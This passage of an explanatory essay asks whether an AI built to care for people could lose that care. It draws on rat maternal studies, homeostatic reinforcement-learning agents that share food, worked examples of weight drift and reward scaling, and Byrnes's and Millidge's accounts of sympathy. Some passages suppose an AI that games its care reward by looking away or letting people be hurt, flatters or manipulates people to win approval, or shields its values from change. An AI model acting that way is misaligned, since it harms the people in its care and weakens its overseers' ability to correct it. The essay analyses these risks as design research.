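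According to illuminem, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed instead to hard-wire a few simple objectives and guardrails into AI, such as "submission to humans", "empathy" and not running people over. In this design, which he calls objective-driven AI, the system would choose actions that meet its objectives within the guardrails.

LeCun's plan includes empathy, so it is closer to Hinton's than it first appears. The main difference is that LeCun's machines would submit to people. A mother takes scissors away from a toddler even if he protests, but a submissive machine would give them back. LeCun's objectives could also conflict, such as when a user orders the system to do something that would hurt him. And even if an objective can't change, the system has to recognize when it applies. An AI with a permanent rule against harming people could still break it by failing to notice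 that someone was in danger.

### What rats suggest about a maternal AI

The rat experiments give Hinton some support because they show that a response to need can grow with exposure and that signals from those in need can help maintain it. Male rats also learn to look after pups, which suggests that a caring system does not have to be female. This fits TechCentral.ie's criticism that Hinton's metaphor is sexist because it assumes care is feminine.

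Contact with pups leads a virgin rat to care for them partly because evolution has already given her the circuits for it. Talking to millions of people would not necessarily make an AI care about them if its developers had not built or trained anything comparable into it. An AI also has no natural fear of people to lose, so the part of sensitization that depends on habituation might have no equivalent.

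A mother rat's care also normally lasts only a few weeks, while Hinton wants AI to protect people indefinitely. A machine's care need not follow the same schedule, but developers would have to decide what it should respond to. If it responded to helplessness, the care might fade as people became more capable, or the system might try to keep them helpless. Care that responded to people's welfare would avoid both problems, provided the system understood what was good for them.

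A baby also doesn't control its mother the way people would want to control a powerful AI. A baby can get milk by crying, but it can't stop her from moving to another country. Even rats with newborn pups have other goals. Agrati and Uriarte describe mothers in a large enclosure that left their litters about ten hours after giving birth to mate with a male elsewhere. A maternal AI would probably have other goals too, and its care would have to outweigh them whenever people's safety was at stake.

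In 2025 Hinton argued that most caring AI systems would choose to keep their maternal instinct because they would not want people to die. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he was asking whether that instinct could survive in a system able to rewrite its own code. Rat studies can't answer this directly, because rats can't edit their own brains. But the preoptic experiments are a reason for caution, because switching off the same region stopped maternal care when done soon after birth and restored it when done two weeks later. An AI that wanted to keep caring could still damage its care drive if it misjudged what a change to its code would do.

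## Simulated agents that share a partner's need

Researchers have already built simulated agents whose own well-being depends partly on a partner's. These agents are much simpler than the maternal AI that Hinton wants. Their care drive is a short formula, so we can work out which parts of it would have to change for the agents to stop helping.

### Reward as relief

The agents learn by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually comes to choose the actions that bring the most reward over time. Designers usually attach rewards to events in the outside world, such as winning a game. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the agent's own simulated body. The body has a quantity to regulate, such as energy, and a set point, which is the ideal level. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its set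 point, and the agent earns a reward when the drive falls:

r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

Here D_t is the drive before the action, D_{t+1} is the drive after it, and β is a constant that sets the size of the rewards. Suppose the set point is 0, the drive is the square of the distance from it, β is 100, and a meal adds 0.1 to the agent's energy. An agent that eats when its energy is −0.4 lowers its drive from 0.16 to 0.09 and gets a reward of 7. At −0.1 the reward for the same meal is 1, and at 0 it is −1, because the meal overshoots the set point. The reward shrinks over a series of meals only because the need shrinks, not because of drift.

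An agent can't profit by going hungry on purpose so that it can enjoy the relief. Agents usually discount later rewards by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. If we add up all the discounted rewards, most of the terms cancel and leave

β[D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …)]

The starting drive, D_0, is fixed, so the agent can raise the total only by keeping its later drives low. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) credits this result to Keramati and Gutkin, who developed the theory.

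### The food-sharing experiments

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, based their first simulation on research with capuchin monkeys, which shared food through a mesh when only one of them could reach it. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, can't act. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step the Possessor chooses EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's energy to High. An agent with High energy that gets no food has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until it gets food. The simulation restarts if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

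A selfish Possessor has no reason to pass food. Eating guarantees that its energy will be High at the next step, while passing always risks leaving it Low, as Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, point out in an earlier version of the work. They therefore added the Partner's drive to the Possessor's:

D = D_self + wD_partner

The coupling weight, w, was 0.5, so the Partner's need counted half as much as the Possessor's own. The experiment compared four conditions, each run 20 times.

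| Condition | Does the Possessor observe the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's need count in its drive? | What it learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | No | Rarely to pass food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely to pass food |
| Affective | No | Yes | To pass food often, whether or not the Partner needed it |
| Full | Yes | Yes | To pass food mainly when the Partner's energy was Low |

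Both agents survived for long periods only when the Possessor's drive included the Partner's need. In the affective condition, Possessors passed so much food that their Partners were rarely Low. As a result, these Possessors passed food to a Low Partner about as seldom as selfish ones did. Measuring care only by counting responses to need would therefore make some of the most reliable helpers look indifferent.

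Nothing in the cognitive condition rewarded the Possessor for acting on what it observed, which makes the condition's failure less surprising. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found the same pattern in a smaller simulation. He notes that removing the coupling removed the only way the partner's state could affect the agent's choices, so his result does not show that observation can never lead to helping. For example, a selfish person who sees that a neighbour is hungry might feed them in the hope of a favour later.

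In another of Yoshida and Man's simulations, even a selfish agent could benefit from keeping its partner alive. Both agents moved around a field, and an accident could leave either of them unable to move until the other brought food. Agents without coupling did not learn to help here either. Each agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, so the benefit may have been too rare to learn from.

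The coupled drive resembles empathic distress more than compassion, because the Partner's hunger is bad for the Possessor. In these simulations, the Possessor could relieve that distress only by feeding the Partner, but an agent with more options might avoid it in other ways.

### Reading a partner's expression

In the first experiments, the simulation copied the Partner's true energy directly into the Possessor's drive. Animals have to judge one another's needs from outward signs, so Yoshida and Man next gave each agent an "expression" of five numbers. A fixed neural network, identical in both agents, generated the expression from the agent's energy. The Possessor used its own energy and expression to train a decoder, a second network that estimated energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression and put the estimate into its drive, again with a weight of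 0.5.

In one test, the Possessor had to fetch food at one end of a five-position corridor and carry it to the Partner at the other. The table gives the average number of steps before either agent's energy went out of bounds. The cognitive and full conditions have two figures because the Possessor observed either the raw expression or the decoded energy.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
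| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Affective | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

The Partner used 0.003 units of energy per step and failed when its energy reached −1, so a Partner that started at its set point and got no food would last about 333 steps. Possessors in the cognitive condition evidently let their Partners starve. Training the decoder clearly improved survival in the full condition, but in the affective condition the margins of error overlap.

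Yoshida and Man were surprised that even an untrained decoder led to some helping. A random network's output still changes with the Partner's energy, and in some runs it may happen to rise as the Partner gets hungrier. That would also explain why survival varied so much between runs.

Yoshida and Man kept the weight at 0.5 throughout and did not test whether helping declined with long exposure. Their formula gives no reason to expect a decline, because it does not depend on how often the Possessor has encountered a hungry Partner. A care drive of this kind does not habituate unless something else in the design weakens it.

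### How a shrinking weight could go unnoticed

The following invented example uses the numbers from the food-sharing simulation but lets the weight shrink. In that simulation, the drive is the negative logarithm of a state's desirability, which is 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. The drive is therefore about 3.00 in a Low state (−ln 0.05) and about 0.05 in a High state. Suppose the Possessor is High, the Partner is Low, and the Possessor looks only one step ahead.

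| Action | Possessor's expected drive | Partner's drive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EAT | 0.051 | 2.996 |
| PASS | 0.346 | 0.051 |

Passing food raises the Possessor's expected drive by about 0.29, because of the 10% risk of hunger, and lowers the Partner's by about 2.94. The Possessor therefore passes food when 2.94w is greater than 0.29, that is, when w is above 0.1.

Now suppose that w starts at 0.5 and loses 5% of its value at each encounter with a hungry Partner, just before the Possessor acts.

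| Exposure | Weight | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.475 | PASS |
| 10 | 0.299 | PASS |
| 20 | 0.179 | PASS |
| 31 | 0.102 | PASS |
| 32 | 0.097 | EAT |

Someone who watched only the Possessor's behaviour would see it help 31 times in a row and then stop, although its care had been fading from the start. Unlike the people Butler described, whose pity weakens while their help stays steady, the Possessor has no practical habit to keep it helping once the weight is too low. An agent that planned further ahead would probably keep sharing at even lower weights, because a Partner that has just eaten usually stays High for several steps, whereas a hungry Possessor can eat at the next one.

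Making help riskier would reveal the drift sooner. If passing food carried a 30% risk of hunger, the Possessor would stop at the 10th exposure instead of the 32nd. Researchers could periodically run this test on a copy of the agent, without putting a real partner at risk.

The weight at which the agent began to help varied widely across Sanyal's simulations. In a single choice between eating and passing, the agent began to pass food at a weight of about 0.91. In a corridor where it had to fetch and carry the food, it helped at every tested weight from 0.25 to 1, so its weight could have fallen by three-quarters and it would still have helped. When Sanyal raised the energy costs of living and moving and changed how much energy food supplied, the agent did not help at any tested weight. Even at the maximum weight, it would have looked indifferent, as an exhausted nurse might.

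A shrinking weight can also produce a false reward. Suppose the Possessor eats while the Partner stays Low, and w falls from 0.5 to 0.475 between the two measurements of drive. The Partner's contribution to the drive falls from 1.498 to 1.423, so the Possessor earns about 0.075β although nobody has helped the Partner. If the weight fell to zero, these rewards would add up to about 1.5β, slightly more than the Possessor would have earned by feeding the Partner at the start. A designer could prevent this by using the same weight to calculate the drive before and after each action.

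### Lowering the weight on purpose

Some designers may want the weight an agent gives to its partner's outcomes to fall over time. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) built agents that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each agent gave a fixed share of weight to its partner's outcomes and the rest to its own. When both agents gave the same share, cooperation rose steeply at a share of around 0.45.

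An agent with a share of 0.6 cooperated in at least 97% of rounds, whatever its partner did. Against a partner that always betrayed it, the agent predicted the betrayals almost perfectly but kept cooperating, and it scored nothing while the partner scored 5 points a round. Albarracin and colleagues suggest lowering the share when a partner exploits the agent. They are also working on a share that depends on the agent's own resources.

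If the weight depended on resources, it should recover when they did, as a tired nurse's concern may recover after a holiday. Lowering the weight in response to exploitation is riskier, because a baby or a very sick patient also takes a great deal and gives little back. The agent would need some way to tell helplessness from exploitation.

### Rescaled rewards

Many learning algorithms rescale rewards during training. *K-Score* (Xia and Li, 2026) describes a common method that subtracts a running average from the reward and divides the result by a running standard deviation. Xia and Li warn that this method works poorly when typical rewards change during training. But rescaling the whole reward does not by itself make an agent more selfish, because it changes the value of the agent's own relief and its partner's relief by the same factor. In the food-sharing example, the threshold would still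 be 0.1. Yoshida and Man's algorithm also included a form of normalization, and their agents still learned to help.

Normalization is more of a problem when care is only one of several rewards. Suppose that helping earns 1.5 and that the spread of the agent's other rewards grows from 1 to 10 as it takes on bigger jobs. Dividing by that spread reduces the helping signal from 1.5 to 0.15, so the agent learns much less each time it helps. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, notes that when an algorithm adds rewards together before normalizing them, the most variable ones can dominate regardless of the weights the designer chose.

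In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) identify another way to lose information about a reward. A widely used method for training language models compares several responses to the same question. If it compares only two and the worse one earns nothing, the better one gets the same learning signal whether it earns one reward or two. An agent trained this way might get no more credit for doing its job and helping someone than for only doing its job. Liu and colleagues avoid this by normalizing each reward separately before adding them up.

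Their experiments also include a case where lowering a weight had little effect on behaviour. They rewarded models for solving maths problems correctly and keeping answers short. Cutting the weight on shortness from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers exceeded the limit, and the rate clearly rose only at 0.25. They trained a separate model at each weight, so the results don't show drift within a single model. But they do suggest that good behaviour is weak evidence that a weight is still where its designer set it.

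A fixed weight can also lose its influence because other rewards grow. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, studied agents that reward one another for cooperating. One existing method uses a token worth 1, which is just enough to make cooperation worthwhile in their version of the prisoner's dilemma. If all the payoffs double, the players face the same dilemma, but the token is now too small.

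The payoffs grew about fivefold during training in one test and decayed in another, to imitate sensors wearing out. Cooperation under the fixed token deteriorated in nearly all the tests. In the food-sharing example, multiplying the Possessor's own drive by five would reduce an effective weight of 0.5 to 0.1, exactly the point at which helping no longer brings a net benefit.

Altmann and colleagues solved the problem by calculating incentives from differences between the agents' rewards, so that the incentives grow and shrink with the payoffs. Their method kept the agents cooperating in most conditions, but it relies on them reporting their rewards truthfully.

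### Novelty bonuses and moving set points

Designers often give agents a bonus for novelty to encourage them to explore. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, analyse a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for an observation the agent has already made N times. The bonus is 1 the first time the agent observes something, 0.5 the fourth time and 0.1 the hundredth. This decline is deliberate. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that such bonuses should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, because a lasting bonus could distort what it learns to do.

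A fading bonus would be a poor basis for care, since the hundredth hungry partner needs food as much as the first. A designer might still use one to get an agent to start approaching its partners. The agent would then have to learn the value of helping before the bonus ran out, or it would stop approaching them.

Whether the loss lasts depends on the type of bonus. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes bonuses that compare an observation with the agent's whole past from those that reset at the start of each episode. An agent's interest in its partner would recover after a break, as a habituated response does, if it came from a bonus that resets. With a lifelong bonus, the decline would persist, which would count as drift. Novelty can also restore some bonuses. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a bonus based on learning progress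 gradually decayed, then jumped when the agent entered an unfamiliar region after about 20 million steps.

Novelty can also distract an agent from need. In one of Viteri and colleagues' examples, an agent can either find out whether an alarm will ever ring or play with a display of random digits and colours. Finding out about the alarm permanently switches off the display. An agent that maximizes the novelty bonus over 64 or more steps always chooses the display.

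A moving set point could weaken care even if w never changed. Yoshida and Man fixed the set point at 0 in their corridor simulation, but a designer might let the agent learn what is normal for each partner, since partners differ. If the set point moves 5% of the way towards the partner's current energy at each step, and that energy stays at −0.6, the gap between them halves in about 14 steps. The drive, which is the square of the gap, falls to about a quarter. The agent would come to treat constant hunger as normal, although it would still respond to a sudden drop in energy.

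Designers can also directly vary how much each need matters. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* describes an earlier model by Konidaris and Barto, in which the weight on each drive changed over time with its priority. If a partner's hunger were one of those drives, it could lose influence whenever another drive became more urgent.

### Mistakes about need

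Helping stopped completely when Sanyal cut the coupling. It also stopped completely when he left the weight unchanged but replaced the reading of the partner's energy with an incorrect one, so nobody could have told from behaviour alone which part had failed.

Yoshida and Man's decoder learns from the Possessor's own body, so a Possessor that is almost always well fed gives it few examples of hunger. If the decoder kept training on recent experience, it might get worse over time at recognizing the Partner's hunger. It could also misread a partner whose expressions differ from the Possessor's own.

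Uncertainty about need and a falling weight make each other worse. In the food-sharing example, a well-fed Possessor with a weight of 0.5 passes food if it estimates more than about an 11% chance that the Partner is Low. With a weight of 0.15, the estimate must be above about 63%. Drift would therefore show first in doubtful cases. Similarly, Coll and colleagues found that people who had watched a lot of intense pain needed stronger signs before calling a face pained. A designer could test for drift by showing the agent ambiguous signs of need, but would have to check the detector separately, because a less confident detector would produce the same result.

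### Networks that stop learning

A neural network can also become worse at learning from rewards that are still correct, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites work by Dohare and colleagues in which standard networks, given a series of tasks, lost all their plasticity within a few million training steps. The survey lists several mechanisms, including units that stop responding to any input and connection weights that grow too large.

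The underlying cause is still unclear. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) studied the algorithm that Yoshida and Man used and found that the randomness of an agent's actions significantly affected the loss. But their agents chose from a continuous range of actions, whereas the Possessor chooses from a short list, so the finding may not apply to it.

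Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found that noise in the environment can speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks but help preserve plasticity in easier ones. The loss was most pronounced early in training. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that most studies switch abruptly between tasks. A machine that looked after the same person for years would mostly face gradual changes, so these tests may exaggerate the problem for it.

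An agent that had lost plasticity might keep delivering food by its usual route but fail to find another if that route were blocked. A nurse who kept old routines after the drive to care had weakened would have the same trouble, but the agent's drive would not have weakened.

One remedy is to reset all or part of the network periodically. Another, continual backpropagation, replaces units that contribute almost nothing. Fully resetting the network that chooses actions would erase the agent's helping routines but would not change the weight w, which is part of the reward formula, so the agent could learn to help again. Resetting a learned need-detector would be more dangerous, because the agent might not recognize that anyone needed help until the detector had been retrained.

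## How a learning agent could avoid or unlearn sympathy

The agents that Yoshida and Man built could relieve their distress about a hungry partner only by feeding it. A more capable agent might learn to ignore the partner instead. It might also learn to tell the partner's hunger from its own, and stop caring if its concern came only from confusing the two. Helping could then decline even if nobody had changed the coupling weight.

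### Sympathy as a reward signal

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, describes human sympathy in the language of reinforcement learning. Byrnes works on AI safety, and he studies sympathy partly because developers might one day want to build something like it into an AI that learns as the brain does. He gives three common words narrow meanings:

- A reward is a signal in the brain, which can be positive or negative. Cheese is not a reward, but eating it produces rewards in a hungry mouse.
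- An innate drive is a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem that produces rewards.
- A desire is a learned idea that has come to seem good because it was active just before a reward. It lasts only as long as it keeps predicting reward.

A nurse's wish to top up a patient's morphine is a desire, whereas the circuit that makes his pain unpleasant for her is a drive. Byrnes calls the drive's output "Sympathy Reward". It is positive when a friend or someone she admires seems happy and negative when they seem to be suffering. Thinking about an absent friend's suffering is enough to trigger the negative signal, which resembles empathic distress.

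In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a circuit that could produce this signal. He does not give a formula, but a simplified version would be

S = A × P × F × I × W

where S is the sympathy reward. A is 1 if the nurse is attending to the patient and 0 if she is not. P is 1 if she sees him as a person and 0 if she does not. F runs from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, I is how important he seems to her, and W is how well he seems to be doing. If A, P and F are all 1, I is 0.5 and W is −10, his pain gives her a reward of −5.

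*Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to respond to suffering, and each changes one of these numbers.

| Failure | Example | Change | New reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not attending | She thinks about her shopping | A falls to 0 | 0 |
| Not seeing a person | She sees a deformity and not a face | P falls to 0 | 0 |
| Seeing an enemy | She decides that a rude patient deserves it | F falls to −1 | +5 |
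| Seeing someone unimportant | He barely matters to her | I falls to 0.1 | −1 |
| Believing he is fine | She tells herself that he is exaggerating | W rises to 0 | 0 |

Byrnes is confident that the brain has innate ways of detecting other people, but calls his account of the sympathy circuit speculative and "oversimplified at best". He does not know exactly where the circuit's neurons are.

### Why looking away can pay

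All five failures weaken or stop an unpleasant signal, or make it pleasant. The learning process that teaches a nurse to relieve pain can therefore also teach her to stop noticing it. Byrnes thinks the simplest strategy is to look away and think about something else, and he briefly links this to compassion fatigue. People can also convince themselves that the sufferer is an enemy, less than a person, unimportant or perfectly all right.

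Suppose a nurse feels 1 unit of discomfort for every minute she attends to a patient's pain. Helping him takes five minutes, and the effort adds 3 units, for a total of 8. If she turns away after a minute, the total is 1. If his pain were four times as unpleasant for her, the totals would be 23 and 4. The advantage of turning away would grow from 7 units to 19, so stronger sympathy can make avoidance more tempting.

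Byrnes therefore finds it more puzzling that people ever keep looking at suffering, and he suggests several reasons why they do. People enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate because others would admire it. Anxiety can also hold their attention against their will. Other social drives help too, including love and a general drive to think about and interact with people.

Involuntary attention could change the nurse's choice. If she turns away but can't stop thinking about the patient for an hour, she loses 60 units to his pain, and helping becomes the better option. But involuntary attention may itself habituate, as when a cat stops turning its head towards a bell. Avoidance could then become easier, even if the patient's pain still upset her whenever she thought about it.

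The wish for approval is a less reliable safeguard. Byrnes discusses people's tendency to blame anyone who gets involved in a problem without solving it, even if that person did some good while the critics did nothing. He explains that we judge people's sympathy by how they behave around someone who is suffering, so we can't judge the sympathy of someone who was never there. A nurse who stays out of the room therefore avoids both seeing the patient's pain and being blamed for failing to relieve it.

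Some of the human evidence fits this account. Figley's trainee Jane kept changing the subject when a client's troubles resembled her own, and Cameron and Payne argued that people hold back compassion when helping seems likely to demand a lot of them. But the doctors Cameron and Inzlicht studied showed no clear sign of having learned to avoid empathy more than other people do. Professional pride might offset the learning, but the theory is hard to test if it can draw on enough such factors to fit almost any result. In the discussion below his post, Byrnes similarly says that he could easily explain the results of most psychology experiments on his ideas, whichever way they came out.

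### Does empathy arise by default?

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, argues that basic empathy doesn't need a special drive. The brain receives few rewards directly but has to judge far more situations, many of them imaginary. So it learns a reward model, which estimates how good or bad a situation is from the brain's internal representation of it.

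An efficient brain would represent "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in overlapping ways, because keeping two complete sets of concepts would take about twice as much storage and experience. A reward model that gives similar estimates for similar representations will then rate her pain as bad, even if only the agent's own pain has ever hurt it.

Millidge expects empathy to be stronger for those who resemble us, and cites evidence that people empathize more with their own group and with more closely related species. He also cites research showing that rats would not pull a lever for food if doing so shocked another rat. In a brain-recording study, Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents at first responded empathically to both sides, then suppressed the response to the other side. Millidge concludes that empathy comes first, and that evolution and learning then strengthen it or hold it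 back. This evidence fits his theory, but would also fit an evolved drive to care most about relatives and allies.

Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the brain easily learns to value similar things differently. A child who loves tofu may be drawn to feta the first time she sees it because the two look alike, but she will learn the difference from her first bite. In the same way, she will learn that she stays hungry when her friend Ahmed eats tofu. Byrnes accepts that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy watching other people hug, but he expects the enjoyment to disappear once the baby's brain learns that watching brings no reward.

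A standard learning rule shows how this could happen. After each event, the agent adjusts its estimate V towards the reward r that it actually received:

V_new = V + α(r − V)

The learning rate, α, sets how much each event changes the estimate. Suppose the agent's own pain gives a reward of −10, another's pain gives 0, and the two happen equally often. An agent that can't tell them apart will settle on an estimate of around −5 for both, so another's pain will keep seeming bad. Once it can fully separate them, its estimate for another's pain after n more exposures is

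V(n) = −5(1 − α)^n

If α is 0.1, the estimate shrinks to −1.7 after ten exposures and −0.6 after twenty. Habituation follows the same kind of curve, so researchers could not identify the cause from the shape of the decline alone.

An agent may unlearn a reaction more slowly when false alarms do little harm. In the comments on *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes gives the example of tensing your stomach at a sign that you might be punched. Even if a punch follows only once in 50 times, tensing may still be worthwhile, so the brain should adjust only a little after each false alarm. People could therefore keep flinching at others' injuries for years, even without a drive to care. Byrnes doubts that such small reactions could explain why people make great sacrifices for others.

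Millidge and Byrnes agree more than a reader would expect from their titles. In the discussion of his post, Millidge agrees that strong optimization would probably remove accidental empathy. He sees this empathy as a starting point that developers could strengthen, and suggests that the brain maintains it by producing real rewards when an empathic response occurs. Byrnes also thinks that lasting sympathy needs a reward function that responds to other people. They still disagree about how much empathy an agent would have without such a reward function.

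Byrnes and Millidge also explain desensitization differently. Byrnes suspects that someone who saw people punched in the stomach every day would stop cringing mainly by learning to direct attention elsewhere, though he isn't sure. Millidge thinks it more likely that the brain would correct its mistaken prediction. He points out that if people managed their empathy to feel better, we would expect them to seek out other people's happiness.

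Researchers could test whether people avoid or unlearn sympathy by repeatedly exposing them to others' joy and pain. Avoidance should weaken only the response to pain, while unlearning should weaken both responses. Habituation could also weaken both, so researchers would need to retest people after a break to distinguish it from unlearning.

### How sympathy could survive learning

Byrnes uses the fear of spiders to explain how a response can last. If you see a large spider and close your eyes, the spider is still there, but an innate detector that relies on sight no longer responds. If that detector were the only source of punishment, you would gradually learn that a nearby spider is harmless as long as your eyes are closed.

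He proposes that the brain generalizes both before and after it produces the reward. A learned predictor detects the belief that a spider is near and triggers a real negative reward. You keep avoiding hidden spiders because believing one is near is itself unpleasant.

Sympathy could work the same way. Faces, voices and touch trigger innate detectors, and a predictor learns which thoughts go with them. Later, the thought of an absent friend in pain can produce a real negative reward. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes suggests that the predictor updates only when another person is physically present, so people don't unlearn compassion whenever they are alone. On this account, the nurse stays distressed after leaving the room until she stops thinking about the patient or convinces herself that he is fine.

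Yoshida and Man's coupled agents had a simpler safeguard. The partner's hunger really was bad for them, so there was no mistake to correct.

The three causes of decline should respond differently to the same tests:

| | Habituation | Avoidance | Unlearning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After a rest | Response at least partly recovers | Agent still looks away if doing so pays | Response stays weak |
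| With an unfamiliar kind of suffering | Much of the response returns | Response may return until the agent learns to avoid this kind too | Response stays weak if the agent has learned that others' pain in general does not hurt it |
| When the agent has to attend | Response stays weak | Response is strong | Response stays weak |

Avoidance and unlearning could occur in software that runs all day at full strength because, unlike habituation on Wagner's model, they don't need any part that tires. Both can also become more severe as the agent gets better at learning. A better planner may find easier ways to escape an unpleasant signal, and an agent with a more accurate world model should distinguish its own pain from other people's sooner. Millidge leaves open whether larger models would empathize more widely or make finer distinctions.

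Greater ability could also make helping less burdensome. If the nurse found a way to stop the pain in half a minute with 0.3 units of effort, the total burden of helping would be 0.8 units, less than that of turning away after a minute. Whether a more capable agent becomes more caring or more evasive therefore depends partly on which improves faster, its skill at helping or its skill at turning away.

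### Making reward depend on others

The most direct protection against unlearning sympathy is to make the agent's reward depend on other people's welfare. Yoshida and Man, among others, have tested this in small simulations. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) introduced a related design that deliberately takes what an agent has learned about harm to itself and applies it to the other agents around it, so the agent doesn't have to confuse itself with them.

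An AI that cared only about how people felt might ignore what they wanted. Byrnes points out that sympathy gives us some reason to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines a powerful AI strapping everyone to tables and putting them on heroin drips. He thinks wanting approval keeps people from doing such things, but an AI that wanted approval might flatter or manipulate people to get it.

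Designers could also rule out one of the five failures by permanently setting the AI to treat everyone as a friend. Byrnes considers this for future AI but has not tested it. But an AI without spite might be worse at recognizing it in others, because in his theory we read other people's feelings partly through our own.

### Rewarding attention

Byrnes suggests rewarding an AI for paying attention to people, to make looking away less attractive. He bases this on an analogy with the human drive to think about others, not on an experiment.

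Whether the agent has a reason to help would depend on which people it is rewarded for attending to. Suppose a person's pain lowers the agent's reward by 1 unit a minute, and attending to him adds a bonus of 1.2. If the agent gets the bonus only for attending to someone in need, it gains 0.2 units a minute by watching him suffer and nothing once he recovers, so it would do better to leave him in pain. If it gets the bonus for attending to anyone, its gain rises from 0.2 to 1.2 when he recovers, so it has a reason to help.

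But the agent could get 1.2 units a minute immediately by visiting someone healthy. A built-in reflex that turned its attention to cries for help might prevent this, if the reflex did not habituate and the agent could not learn to block it.

### Rewarding relief without punishing exposure

Designers could instead reward the agent when suffering falls but not punish it for encountering suffering. The agent would then have no distress to escape, but it could benefit from harm. Suppose a person's suffering rises from 0 to 10 and then returns to 0. An agent that loses a point for each point of increase and gains one for each point of decrease ends with a total of zero. Without the penalty, it gains 10 points every time someone gets hurt and recovers, so it can earn more by hurting people and then helping them.

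Punishing the agent only for harm it causes would remove its incentive to hurt people, but it would still benefit from letting them get hurt. For example, a nurse rewarded this way would earn more by treating bedsores than by turning patients to prevent them.

The agent could also earn reward by looking away. If the reward depends on how much suffering the agent currently perceives, turning away from a person whose suffering is 10 earns it 10 points. The designers could have the agent assume that suffering continues until it sees evidence of recovery, but it might then spend time checking on people who had been well for weeks.

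Research on people offers some indirect support for making exposure less unpleasant. Klimecki's compassion training increased people's positive feelings while they watched distressing clips, and people in Cameron's card experiments stopped avoiding empathy when they believed they were good at it. But neither result shows that people would keep helping after months of exposure, or that the same approach would work in an artificial agent.

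### Fixing values after training

If continued learning erodes sympathy, developers could stop the agent from updating its desires while letting it keep learning facts. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes considers a complete stop too crude and prefers to pause only some updates, much as he thinks the brain does when nobody else is present. He supports this with argument and the human example, not tests in AI.

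Making an agent's values permanent would protect against unlearning sympathy but not against avoidance, because an agent that disliked suffering would still have a reason to look away. A care drive that could not change might also, if it responded to the wrong things, be as hard to correct as a fear of harmless spiders, which Byrnes notes may survive thousands of encounters.

Byrnes's 2026 post describes a dilemma about when to stop updating an AI's values. If the updates continue, the AI may eventually find situations where the reward no longer matches what its designers intended. If they stop, the meaning of those values may shift as the AI learns more about the world. For example, an AI trained to respond to pained faces and voices might neglect a paralysed patient who communicates only by typing. Byrnes leans towards letting values keep updating, partly because human values do. He also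 corrects his earlier view that pausing updates helps make an agent kind. He now thinks pausing alone produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and that the reward has to depend on whether the agent believes others are happy.

An agent might also protect its values. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to start craving them, and a caring AI might avoid experiences that would make it care less. But if repeated contact with suffering were one of those experiences, the AI could keep caring only by staying away from people who needed its sympathy.

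## Chatbots in long emotional conversations

People now take their troubles to chatbots as well as to friends, nurses and therapists. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024) argued in *In praise of empathic AI* that chatbots might have an advantage as listeners, because people grow tired and become reluctant to empathize, while ChatGPT keeps expressing empathy without decline.

They based this on their own conversations with ChatGPT, using prompts modelled on classic psychology experiments. When they asked it to express empathy without giving advice, it expressed sorrow at their worries and joy at their successes. They also found that it did not avoid empathizing with strangers or favour one group over another.

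This was an informal test of an early version of ChatGPT, and the article describes it in a few sentences without giving scores. ChatGPT had probably learned from text about the same classic experiments, so its answers may partly reflect what people write about how empathy ought to work. As evidence about people, the article cites Cameron's card experiments, which did not test whether years of exposure reduce empathy.

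*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that language models did well on standard psychological tests of cognitive empathy but scored significantly lower than people on affective empathy. It concludes that models can give consistent support without emotional fatigue. But these tests measure responses at one time, so they can't show whether a model's support would stay consistent over a long conversation.

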